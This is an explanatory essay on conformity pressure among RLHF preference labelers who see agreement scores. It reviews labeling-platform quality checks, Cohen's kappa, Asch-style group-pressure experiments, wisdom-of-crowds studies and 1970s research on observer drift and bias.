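# Conformity pressure when labelers see how closely they match the expected answer

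## What labelers are scored against and how a score could change their answers

Preference labelers, also called annotators or raters, compare responses from an AI system and record which one is better. AI companies use these records to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most labelers are paid, and whoever pays them wants some assurance that they read the responses. A common check is to count how often a labeler's answers match those from another source. Some labelers can see this count. They may then start giving whichever answer they think will match, so the records would contain guesses about other people's judgments instead of the labelers' own.

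### How preference data come about

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) splits the process into four steps. Labelers rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness. If several people judged the same output, the company combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. It then trains a reward model, a second model that scores how well any response meets the criterion. Finally, it adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Some related methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings.

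For each item, a labeler reads a prompt and two responses and chooses between the responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants chose on a five-point scale running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Often the record keeps only which response was preferred. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual mathematical model, which treats that label as a random draw that favors the first response with some probability *p*. Honest labelers can therefore disagree with each other, or with their own answers from another day. Liu and colleagues contrast this with sorting images, where each picture has a correct label. With preferences, it is hard to tell a careless labeler from one with unusual taste.

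Processing then removes much of the disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) states that developers train reward models to predict the majority label and drop or down-weight the items on which labelers disagree most.

### Where the expected answer comes from

The expected answer, which a labeler has to match, often comes from an answer key. A project mixes gold items, which have preset answers, in with the ordinary ones. Appen's *Quality Management*, a lesson for customers of its large labeling platform, describes this process. The customer writes the gold items, and workers lose accuracy when their answers don't match the customer's. A worker whose accuracy falls below the minimum must leave the job, and Appen discards their judgments and has someone else redo them.

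Labelers can also be scored against a reviewer's judgment instead of an answer key. In Label Studio, a widely used labeling program, a reviewer accepts, rejects or corrects each answer. HumanSignal's *Member performance dashboard* describes the score as an average in which an acceptance counts as 1, a rejection as 0, and a correction as the level of agreement between the original answer and the corrected one. If a reviewer rejects an answer and then corrects it, with 42% agreement, the labeler gets (0 + 0.42) / 2, or 21%.

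When there is no answer key, a project can score labelers against each other. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) had eight crowdworkers label each political Reddit post and calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other seven. The researchers flagged workers below 25% as malicious and had their posts relabeled. Later batches went only to workers who had labeled at least 20 posts and agreed with the majority on at least half of them.

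A labeler's answer can also be compared with one other person's. A rater of Google's AI products told the journalist Varsha Bansal that raters whose ratings differed had to hold "consensus meetings" (Guardian article, reposted in Casilli, 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*). In her account, the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing the answer.

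These sources can overlap. Potato's *Quality Control Features*, the manual of another labeling program, describes a setting that turns an ordinary item into a gold item once enough labelers, three by default, have agreed on it. Later labelers are then scored against the majority's answer. Potato leaves automated raters out of that count because similar tools make the same mistakes, which would end up in the key. People who all guessed at the same popular answer would have much the same effect, and the setting doesn't protect against that.

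Whether labelers should try to match an expected answer depends on what the labels are for. Coyne argues that a key written by the designers fits projects in which labelers stand in for the designers and apply their standards to new cases. A labeler on such a project who asks "what would the company say?" is doing the job properly. Agreement among labelers is also a sensible check on factual questions. But if a project wants to know what a population prefers, Coyne thinks neither the key nor agreement is a suitable check, since disagreement is part of what the project is measuring. The worry about conformity applies to these projects, where the label is supposed to be the labeler's own view.

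### When a labeler finds out

A labeler may know the expected answer before answering. RedBrick AI, which makes software for labeling images, lets a project manager choose whether labelers can see the reference answer while they work on an evaluation task. When labelers can see the reference answer, matching it is weak evidence of their own judgment.

More often, labelers learn whether they matched the expected answer after they respond, one item at a time. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* recommends gold items partly to teach workers. The worker sees the correct answer and the reason for it, and can contest the item as wrong or unfair. If the customer then changes the correct answer, the worker's score changes too. If the customer ticks "Hide Answer", workers don't see the answer or learn that the item was a test.

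A labeler may instead see a running total. Label Studio lets labelers open their own performance page, which shows their score. HumanSignal's *Members dashboard* describes a fuller view for managers, with separate figures for a labeler's agreement with other labelers, with the answer key and with reviewers, and a colored grid showing how closely each pair of people agrees.

Many labelers never learn whether their answers matched the expected ones. Potato gives them no feedback on gold items unless a project turns it on, and according to its manual, this is to track quality without influencing how people label. A check is overt if the labeler knows it is happening and covert if she does not, but even an overt check can hide which items it uses. Appen's workers know that every page has a gold item but not which one, so the only safe course is to treat every item as if it could be the gold one.

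### Counting matches

The simplest agreement score is percent agreement, the share of items on which two people gave the same answer. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, advise against relying on it, partly because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

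It equals 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two labelers judge 100 items in each of two tasks.

| | Is this response harmful? | Which response is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the first answer | 5 (harmful) | 45 (A) |
| Both give the second answer | 85 (harmless) | 45 (B) |
| They differ | 10 (5 each way) | 10 (5 each way) |
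| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

Percent agreement is the same in both tasks, but in the harm task most of it comes from nearly all the responses being harmless. If a labeler marked all 100 responses harmless without reading any, and a colleague marked 10 of them harmful, they would still agree on 90, but the labeler's kappa would be zero.

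Kappa discounts agreement that comes from always picking the common answer, but not agreement that comes from predicting what other labelers will say about each item. The second kind varies with the items, so it looks exactly like shared judgment. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of 40,476 preference comparisons, reports a weighted kappa (which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones) above 0.8 in every part of the data. That is strong by the usual conventions, but Klie and colleagues call those conventions arbitrary and stress that high agreement does not guarantee good labels.

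An honest labeler can also score only so high on matters of taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68% of them. Where their first preference had been slight, the figure was 58.6%. If each choice is an independent draw between two options, a labeler who repeats herself 68% of the time can match a fixed set of answers at most 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), even if those answers record her own leanings perfectly. The sample is small and the calculation is rough, but it suggests that she could reach a target well above 80% only by doing something other than reporting her preference at the time. Inconsistent preferences also make the checks less reliable. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calculated that comparison with an expert misjudges labelers more often on data where preferences are close to evenly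 split.

### Learning, effort and majority prediction

A labeler's agreement score can rise for different reasons, one of which is that her answers have become more accurate. Suppose a prompt asks whether an astronaut standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. Response A says yes and response B, correctly, says no. A labeler who believes the popular story picks A, misses the gold item, reads the explanation and gets the next such item right. Her accuracy, meaning her closeness to a truth that does not depend on what labelers say, has risen along with her score.

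Another labeler could answer correctly but clicks through without reading until a bonus depends on his score. Liu and colleagues model this case. In one version, a labeler either reports a real preference or flips a coin, and a "commitment level" between 0 and 1 sets how often he reports the real preference. The company cannot see this level, so it estimates it from gold items and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

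The next example is a matter of taste. The prompt asks for a condolence note to a colleague, and response A is two plain sentences while response B is longer and warmer. A labeler prefers A but suspects that most people would choose B, so she chooses B. This is majority prediction, which means answering with what one thinks most others will say instead of one's own judgment. Her score goes up, but the record now contains a preference she does not have. Majority prediction can also lead to wrong answers on the factual item. If she is scored against the majority instead of a correct key, and she expects most of the others to believe the story about the Great Wall, she can expect a better score for the false answer.

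Effort and majority prediction also differ mathematically. In a second version of their model, Liu and colleagues multiply the difference in quality between two responses by the labeler's commitment level before converting it into a probability. If 70% of people prefer B, a labeler at level 0 picks B half the time, and one at level 1, the ideal, picks it 70% of the time. A labeler who always picks the likely winner chooses B nearly every time, which corresponds to a level far above 1. The model only allows levels up to 1, so it can't represent this labeler, and a test designed to catch labelers who answer at random would easily pass her.

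Psychologists make a related distinction between two kinds of conformity, which means changing an answer toward other people's because it is theirs. Under informational influence, a person takes the others' answers as evidence of what is correct and changes her mind. Under normative influence, she changes only what she reports, because she wants approval or a reward, or fears a penalty. Reading the explanation of a missed gold item is an example of informational influence, and is usually welcome. The bullied rater in the consensus meeting is a very clear case of normative influence. Other cases are harder to classify, since a labeler who keeps hearing that most people prefer the warmer note may come to prefer it herself, and the label alone does not show whether she changed her mind or only her answer.

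### The worry as a chain of claims

Nobody seems to have tested the whole worry in an experiment on preference labelers. Most of the evidence comes from classroom observers, exam markers, crowdworkers and others whose judgments were checked in a similar way. Breaking the worry into claims that could fail separately helps show what each case can contribute.

1. Labelers learn their agreement score.
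2. The score matters to them.
3. They can guess the expected answer.
4. They give that answer in place of their own.
5. The data lose real variation as a result.
6. The model trained on the data inherits the loss.

The opening claim is less certain than it sounds. Klie and colleagues reviewed 314 papers on text datasets that reported human annotation or validation, and found only 28 that mentioned control questions and 24 that mentioned giving annotators feedback. Papers can omit such details, and they contain little about commercial work. But in a Communications Workers of America (CWA) survey of 160 data workers in the United States, only 14% said that the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear. People who do not know what the score measures may still fear it, but they will find it harder to adjust their answers to improve it.

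Labelers can lose work over a low score, which makes it easier to believe that a score could change their answers. Klie and colleagues warn that annotators may game targets tied to a bonus. But not every sanction depends on matching the expected answer. The project behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a large preference dataset, removed more than 350 labelers who had failed several checks. Those checks included written reasons for a sample of their choices, and guessing the majority answer doesn't help much with writing a reason.

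How well labelers can guess the expected answer, and whether they need to, depends on the items. Liu and colleagues recommend gold items that have a highly certain answer and look like all the others. On these items, a labeler's own judgment nearly always matches the expected answer, so an honest labeler passes without guessing. The pressure to conform comes from answer keys that give one answer to contested questions, and from checks against the majority answer, which cover every item, even when the vote is close.

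The claim that labelers give the expected answer *in place of their own* assumes they had one. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding any opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a labeler has no preference between two condolence notes, her guess about the majority replaces a random choice rather than an opinion.

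The loss of minority answers to conformity is easy to confuse with the loss from majority voting, which discards them even when every labeler is honest. A team that keeps the individual votes can recover what majority voting discarded. But if labelers in the minority voted for the answer they thought was expected, their own opinions were never recorded, and a reward model trained on those votes will treat a question that divides labelers 70–30 as though nearly everyone agreed.

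## Group-pressure experiments, from Asch's lines to shared estimates

Psychologists have long studied whether people will give an expected answer in place of their own. The American psychologist Solomon Asch began publishing the best-known experiments in 1951. People judging alone almost never got his questions wrong, so a wrong answer in a group was strong evidence of the group's influence. Later researchers gave people privacy, paid them for accuracy, or asked for opinions instead of facts, which brings the experiments closer to a labeler's situation.

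### A minority of one

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure. A male college student joined a group in a classroom for what looked like a simple test of visual judgment. On each of 18 trials, the group members called out in turn which of three lines was as long as a standard line. Everyone else in the group, usually seven to nine people, was working for Asch. On 12 "critical" trials they all named the same wrong line, which was off by between 3/4 inch and 1 3/4 inches. The student sat next to last, so he heard nearly all of their answers before he gave his own. Asch had told the others not to argue with him or act surprised, and the student's answers had no consequences for him except in how he looked to the group.

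In a control group of 37 students who wrote their answers privately, 35 made no errors. The 123 students who faced a majority gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the critical trials, in which the majority was wrong. Carelessness can't explain this, because only 3 of their 738 answers were wrong when the majority was right.

Few students were close to the average. About a quarter (24%) never gave a wrong answer, while a slightly larger group gave wrong answers on at least eight of the 12 critical trials, including six students who did so on all 12. If labelers differ this much, some would label entirely on their own judgment and others would mostly repeat the expected answer. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, emphasizes that most answers in Asch's experiment, 63.2%, went against the majority.

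*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), a shorter article, reports what the students told Asch afterwards. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some didn't want to spoil his results, and some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. All who yielded underestimated how often they had, so a survey asking labelers whether they conform would probably give too low a figure. A few of the independent students came to believe that the majority was right, but kept reporting what they saw because they thought that was their job. Labelers need the same attitude when the goal is to learn people's preferences.

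Asch also varied the size of the majority. Students made errors 3.6% of the time against a single opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and adding more opponents made little further difference. Unanimity mattered much more. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors. Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter always picked a line that was further from the truth than the majority's. But if an ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally.

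### Matters of opinion

Asch's line task has a correct answer, but many preference comparisons do not. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested both kinds of question on 202 students in Bern, each of whom sat with five confederates. On the line task, students who were not paid for correct answers got 33% of the critical trials wrong, close to Asch's figure. The paper cites an earlier meta-analysis that found an average of 25% across 44 strict replications. The students then answered yes or no to five political questions, again aloud and after hearing most of the group. The confederates' answer to each question was randomly assigned.

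When the group said that trade unions in Switzerland should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when the group said no. The gap was 48 points on whether citizens should have more liberties and 23 points on whether the federal government should have more power, and it averaged 38 points over the five questions.

A simple model helps in reading these numbers. Suppose a share *c* of students repeat whatever the group says and the rest give their own view, and that a share *q* would say yes if left alone. Then:

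- the share saying yes when the group says yes is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*
- the share saying yes when the group says no is (1 − *c*)*q*

The difference between the two is *c*. For the union question, *c* is 0.43 and *q* is 0.29 / 0.57, or about 0.51. So students who were split almost evenly would show a clear majority for unions in one room and against them in the other. This is only an estimate, because Franzen and Mader did not ask anyone privately. They do describe an older experiment, by the psychologist Richard Crutchfield, that compared people judging alone with people who saw a group's answers. Of those judging alone, 19% agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who saw a group agree, even though the answers were anonymous.

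The Swiss questions were moderate, and Franzen and Mader concede that students may rarely have thought about them. Labelers often lack a settled opinion too, so this weakness also makes the experiment a better comparison for labeling.

### Privacy, commitment and a shared reward

Labelers usually work alone at a screen, where no one can show disapproval in person. In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard reported how privacy affects Asch's result in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They had 101 students at New York University judge two series of lines, with 12 critical trials in each. In the face-to-face version, three confederates answered aloud. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, who pressed buttons to answer and watched lights that seemed to show the answers of three others but were controlled by the experimenters.

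| Condition | Mean wrong answers out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on a sheet the student kept | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, with a reward for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |

Privacy reduced the errors, but most remained. Some students did not realize they were anonymous, so the true effect of privacy may be larger. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the remaining errors mainly to informational influence, meaning the students took the lights as evidence about the lines.

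Writing an answer down before seeing the others' had a much larger effect. The erasable pad helped less than paper, and Deutsch and Gerard suspect that students who wrote on paper felt that somebody might see it, even if they were going to throw the sheet away. Labelers also commit themselves, since they normally record a choice before they find out whether it matched. This protects only that answer, because they give the next one after learning how the last one compared.

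In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, a group reward for accuracy led to more errors. The experimenters told these students that they belonged to one of 20 groups, and that every member of the five groups with the fewest errors would win a pair of Broadway tickets. Repeating a wrong answer therefore hurt the group, yet errors more than doubled, to over half of the critical trials. Seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, which none of the students in the ordinary anonymous condition did. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that merely belonging to a group had strengthened normative influence. With 11 to 15 students in each condition, the exact figures are not very reliable, but the difference is large. This is a reason to be careful with bonuses for a whole labeling team, even if the bonus is for accuracy.

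### Paying individuals for accuracy

If people conform because they lose nothing by answering wrongly, paying them to be right should make them more independent. Franzen and Mader gave half of their students one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of the 20 francs that everyone received. The paid students answered wrongly on 25% of critical trials, compared with 33% for the unpaid students. A larger payment might have reduced conformity further.

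*The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) found that accuracy incentives reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. According to Franzen and Mader's summary of the design, 90 people did eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 by finishing in the top 12% for accuracy. On the easy version, the prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%. On the hard version, people with a chance at the prize followed the confederates more than people without one, and Baron and colleagues found the same in a second experiment.

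This makes sense if people treat others' answers as evidence. Someone who can clearly identify the man has the best chance of winning the prize if she trusts her eyes. If she could barely see him, two people who agree with each other look like a better guide than her own impression, and she has more reason to follow them when the answer matters more.

Franzen and Mader review other experiments with payments, which gave mixed results. Bhanot and Williamson had 391 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk answer 60 trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer. Offering up to $3 for a correct answer made them choose the popular one more often. A Japanese experiment found that individual rewards eliminated conformity, but the relevant condition had only ten people. Franzen and Mader think their own result casts doubt on the claim that incentives increase conformity. That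 seems too strong, because anyone can check the length of a line by looking, and Baron and colleagues would expect payment to reduce conformity on that task too. Trivia questions differ because a worker who doesn't know the answer can't find it by looking harder.

Close preference comparisons are more like the trivia questions than Asch's lines. A bonus for "accuracy" on them gives an unsure labeler a reason to look for any clue about what others would choose.

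### Seeing other people's estimates

Asch's majority gave wrong answers on purpose, but in ordinary work other people's answers are honest and often helpful, so using them might improve everyone's judgment. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. Each student sat in a closed cubicle and answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, giving five estimates for each. Between rounds, students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's individual estimates for others, and nothing new for the rest. The researchers paid only for closeness to the truth and did not reveal the correct answers until the end, so nobody could earn anything by matching the others.

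The students' estimates moved closer together whenever they saw what others had said, while the spread hardly changed among students who did not see other estimates. The group's average improved only slightly, which Lorenz and colleagues attributed to an oddity of the questions. The true number of murders was 198 and the median first guess was 170, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average up to 838. Students who moved toward that average were therefore raising guesses that were mostly too low.

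An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use shows how spread and accuracy are related:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

Individual error is the squared distance of one estimate from the truth, collective error is the squared distance of the group's average from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 70 and 110. Their average is 90, so the collective error is 100, the diversity is 400 and the average individual error is 500. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 85 and 95. Both are now more accurate, and the average individual error falls to 125, but their average guess is still 90, so combining their answers gives no better an estimate than before.

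That person is also worse off in one way, because the truth lay between the original guesses but lies outside the new ones. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the 12 estimates were above the truth and how many were below, and taking the smaller number. The best possible score is six, and seeing others' estimates lowered the score by about one compared with the control condition. An outsider who took the narrow range as a sign of reliability would be more confident than before in a range that misses the truth.

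The students also rated how certain they were on a six-point scale after the first and last estimates. Their certainty rose more when they had seen the others' answers than when they had not.

### When shared estimates help

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, disputed the idea that social influence generally makes a group's estimate less accurate. In an online experiment, they randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to networks of 40 or to a control group whose members revised their answers alone. In decentralized networks everyone saw the estimates of the same number of contacts, while in centralized networks one person's estimates were visible to everyone else.

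Becker's (2018) dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, includes this experiment and reports that the average estimate in decentralized networks became more accurate even as opinions grew more alike. In centralized networks, the group followed the central person, and its average was as likely to get worse as to get better.

The improvement occurs because people whose estimates are close to the truth tend to revise them less. Other researchers found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the data from Zurich. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 70 and 98, which average 76. The third is sure of her answer and keeps it. The other two each move halfway toward the average of the guesses they see, to 72 and 74.5. The group's average rises to 81.5 because the two less accurate guesses moved toward the most accurate one, which stayed at 98.

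This doesn't happen in every decentralized group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the initial estimates are distributed.

Becker's encouraging result transfers poorly to preference labels, partly for reasons he gives himself. It concerns numerical estimates, which people can adjust a little at a time. For either/or questions, he notes, confident people seem to be more accurate only when the majority is already right. If the majority is wrong, its confident members may make the error more common. He knew of no experiment that had tested this for simple exchanges of answers. Matters of taste also have no correct answer for well-informed people to pull others toward, so no gain in accuracy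 offsets the loss of variety in the answers. An answer key works much like the person at the center of a centralized network, since it draws every labeler toward the judgment of whoever wrote it.

### From hearing answers to guessing them

In all these experiments, people saw or heard others' answers before giving the answer that counted. Most labelers get only a score afterwards and have to work out the expected answer themselves. A labeler who sees a running total of 72% knows that she often misses, but not on which items or in which direction. Item-by-item feedback is more useful, because after 50 corrections she may have noticed that the longer response usually wins and can apply that to the next pair. Since guessing the expected answer is harder than copying it, conformity should be weaker among labelers than among Asch's students. But a labeler can lose her job, while Asch's students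 risked only some embarrassment.

A score also doesn't show a labeler whether anyone agreed with her. In the project that compared each crowdworker with the majority of seven others, a worker who disagreed with all seven would have missed the majority, and so would a worker who disagreed with only four, even though the other three agreed with her. Asch found that even one ally greatly reduced conformity, but his students could hear their ally. A labeler who sees only that she missed the majority may imagine that the group was unanimous. Showing her how the vote was split might restore some of the ally's effect, though none of these experiments tried it.

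A footnote in Lorenz and colleagues' paper contains one hint that people adjust to answers they have not yet seen. The students' first estimates, made before they saw anyone else's, already seemed less spread out on the questions where the group would later share its answers. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have chosen more cautious numbers to avoid ending up too far from the others. The difference came mainly from the crime questions, and the researchers had not set out to test it, but these students were in much the same position as a labeler who knows that a comparison is coming.

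## Classroom and family observers who knew whose records theirs would be compared with

In the 1970s several psychologists studied people in much the same position as labelers. These observers watched children in classrooms, playrooms and family homes and wrote down what the children did. A second person's record of the same minutes was used to check theirs. The observers couldn't copy that record because they didn't see it before finishing their own, but they often knew the two would be compared. In one experiment they also knew whose record theirs would be compared with, and their records shifted toward that person's.

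### Coding a classroom

Researchers testing ways to improve children's behavior needed someone to count how often the children misbehaved, and they typically used college students. *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability* (Wildman, 1974) reprints the manual for one coding system for recording misbehavior. The observer watches for 20 seconds, then has 10 seconds to note which of nine kinds of disruptive behavior occurred, including leaving the chair, touching other people's property, making noise and aggression.

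The manual leaves less to taste than a preference comparison does. A child who turns around in her seat counts as disruptive only if her chin moves more than 90 degrees, and she is allowed a minute and a half to sharpen a pencil. But the observer still has to judge whether a cough was deliberate, which counts as speaking out of turn, or automatic, which doesn't.

These researchers used "reliability" to mean a version of percent agreement, but Wildman did not count intervals in which neither observer saw disruption. If two observers both noted talking in 12 intervals, and only one noted it in another 8, their agreement was 12/20, or 60%, however many quiet intervals there were. Observers therefore couldn't get a high score just because the children mostly behaved.

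Some experiments compared an observer with a partner. Others used an answer key, which the researchers called a criterion.

### When the checks seemed to stop

A common procedure was to train observers until they reached a set level of agreement, then send them out to work alone. This is safe only if they work as well alone as in training. Reid (1970), in *Reliability Assessment of Observation Data*, checked observers openly at first, then covertly once they believed nobody could check them. Every observer became less accurate. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, report that the average fall was 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of covert checks. They add that the code was complex, with 33 categories, and that the median observer had trained for only six hours.

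Reid and DeMaster (1972), in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, repeated the experiment with two student assistants in a preschool playroom. After three weeks of training, the researchers told the pair that they would now watch different children, so there would be no objective way to assess their accuracy. In fact, both watched the same child for the last 15 minutes of each day. Their agreement fell from 82% on the last day of training to 27% the next day, and it never rose above 42% over the following nine days. With only two assistants, one being careless could have caused most of the fall.

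Researchers called this observer drift, a slightly misleading name for a sudden fall followed by a fairly stable level. The term also covers observers gradually becoming stricter or more lenient in how they apply a definition. Comparing partners' records can miss this gradual change completely if both partners drift in the same direction.

Taplin and Reid then tried to find out which kinds of checks would prevent the sudden fall. They trained 18 students at the University of Wisconsin to code a video of mothers and children in a living room. Each student had to average at least 70% agreement with the answer key on two consecutive days, and learned her score after each training session. The students then began what they thought was the real data collection, in three groups of six:

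- The no-check group heard that nobody would monitor their work any longer.
- The random-check group heard that the experimenter would later check about 20% of their sheets, chosen at random.
- The spot-check group heard that checks would happen only on days announced in advance.

The researchers secretly scored every session. Average agreement with the key fell from 81% to 65% on the first day after training. The researchers had expected random checks to reduce or eliminate the fall, but found no significant difference between the groups overall. The spot-check group did do better on its two announced days than on the days around them, and the other groups showed no such pattern.

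Part of the fall probably had a cause other than observers slackening when they thought nobody was checking. If that were the only cause, the random-check group should have held up better, since any of its sheets might have been checked. Coaching and daily scores stopped when training did. Training also ended as soon as a student had two good days in a row, and some good days are partly luck, so her score would tend to fall afterwards even if she carried on exactly as before. Taplin and Reid similarly suggest that observers may pass the test on easy material. In their data, agreement was lower when the behavior on the tape was more complex (a correlation of −0.52).

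None of this explains the rise on announced days, which also appeared in a second small study by Reid and DeMaster. Partway through that study, its four observers happened to attend a psychology lecture that described Reid's earlier deception, and they looked surprised. Their agreement that day was close to the level required in training, but it fell again the next day.

Wildman's experiment gives a cleaner comparison because she mixed overt and covert checks in random order after training had ended. Sixteen students coded videotapes of nursery-school children and knew only about the overt checks. The difference between overt and covert checks was statistically significant but much smaller than in the other experiments.

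| Experiment | Observers | Overt check | Covert check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and DeMaster, first study | 2 | 82% (last day of training) | 27% (next day) |
| Reid and DeMaster, second study | 4 | 76% and 72% (announced days) | 57% to 66% |
| Taplin and Reid | 18 | 81% (last day of training) | 65% (next day) |
| Wildman | 16 | 68% | 64% |

The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is consistent. If a labeler knows which items are gold items, her score on them will probably overstate how well she does on the rest. However, that could be entirely because she concentrates harder when she is being checked, rather than because she is conforming.

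### Two assessors with different standards

In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues found a way to tell effort from conformity. Two assessors recorded the same behavior at the same time as the observers, but each assessor used a different version of the code. According to Wildman's dissertation, *The Effect of Bias Instructions on the Judgments and Interobserver Agreements* (1977), the assessors deliberately scored four of the nine categories differently from each other.

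In the overt condition, the researchers told the observers which of the two assessors would check them. Both assessors recorded, so the researchers could score the same record for agreement with the assessor the observers expected and with the other assessor. In the covert condition, the observers did not know that anyone was measuring their agreement.

Observers consistently agreed more with the assessor they expected to check them. Wildman adds that they changed how they recorded the four altered categories to fit that assessor's definitions. When they didn't know they were being checked, their agreement with both assessors was much lower.

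A made-up example shows why this design works. Suppose assessor A counts a tapping pencil as noise and assessor B does not. An observer who expects A to check her agrees with A 80% of the time and with B 65%. When she thinks nobody is checking, she agrees with each of them 50% of the time.

- Agreement with A minus agreement with B is 15 points. Effort cannot explain this difference, because both scores come from the same record, which she made with the same amount of care.
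- Agreement with B minus agreement in the covert condition is also 15 points. She had no reason to please B, so this part of the rise could come from paying closer attention.

A's version of the code might simply be easier to agree with. But that would not explain the advantage moving to B when observers expected B instead, which Wildman's description implies it did.

Romanczyk and colleagues' results suggest that both things happened. During covert checks, observers recorded less disruptive behavior than either assessor, as one would expect if they were paying less attention. The observers had at least three months of training and experience, according to Taplin and Reid, and used a simpler code than Reid's. It is therefore hard to attribute their adjustments to a beginner's confusion about the definitions.

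This is good evidence for two steps in the argument about labelers: people can work out an expected answer they have not seen, and they will then give it. It is weaker evidence that they gave up their own judgment. Whether a tapping pencil counts as noise depends on a convention, and an observer might reasonably think the convention is whatever the person checking uses. That attitude suits labelers who judge on the company's behalf, but not those whose own preferences are the data.

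### Moving a threshold

An observer can match an assessor without recording anything she believes is false. Wildman's dissertation explains this with signal detection theory, a model of how people decide whether a faint signal is present. The model separates *sensitivity*, how well an observer can tell signal from noise, from *bias*, how much evidence she wants before she says yes. Sensitivity stays fairly stable, but a new instruction can change bias at once. An observer who expects a lenient assessor can let more borderline coughs pass as automatic, and each decision will seem defensible.

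Wildman tested this on untrained observers with slides of a girl whose head was turned at various angles. Brief instructions to be stricter or more lenient changed how often they said "True". When she told people who said it often to be stricter, and people who said it rarely to be more lenient, the two groups' totals moved closer together, but they agreed on no more of the individual slides than before. The instruction to be lenient also made people less accurate.

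A labeler who hears only that she marks too many responses as harmful could react in the same way. She can match the expected total by raising her threshold, without getting better at judging which responses others consider harmful. A manager watching the totals would think the problem had gone away.

### Feedback on what observers recorded

In the studies so far, observers adjusted to a check they knew about in advance. O'Leary, Kent and Kanowitz (1975), in *Shaping Data Collection Congruent with Experimental Hypotheses*, studied what happens when someone reacts to the records as they come in. Four observers coded four kinds of disruptive behavior from classroom videotapes. The researchers labeled one set of tapes "baseline" and the other "treatment", and told the observers to expect two of the behaviors to decrease during treatment and the other two to stay the same. But the researchers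 had matched the two sets so that each behavior was equally common in both.

During the treatment tapes, the experimenter gave observers positive feedback when they reported decreases in the two target behaviors, and also gave negative feedback. The observers recorded the target behaviors less often, although the children on the tapes had not improved. The observers' records of the other two behaviors did not change, so they had not simply become less attentive. O'Leary and colleagues advise researchers to avoid feedback that depends on what an observer reports.

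The observers had both an expectation and feedback, so this experiment alone cannot show which of the two mattered. Kent, O'Leary and two colleagues had reported in 1974 that an expectation without such feedback changed observers' overall impressions but not their coded records. *Field Evaluation of Observer Bias* (Skindrud, 1973), a study in family homes, also found no large bias from expectation. Five of its seven observers knew which families had a problem child and which had started therapy. Their records did not significantly favor the expected pattern. They reported more bad behavior in every kind of family when they knew about the checks, but a comparison of five people with two is weak evidence.

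The feedback therefore seems to have caused most of the effect, as far as one can tell from such small studies. Though not identical to an agreement score, an experimenter's approval is similar because both tell a person afterward whether she gave the answer someone was hoping for.

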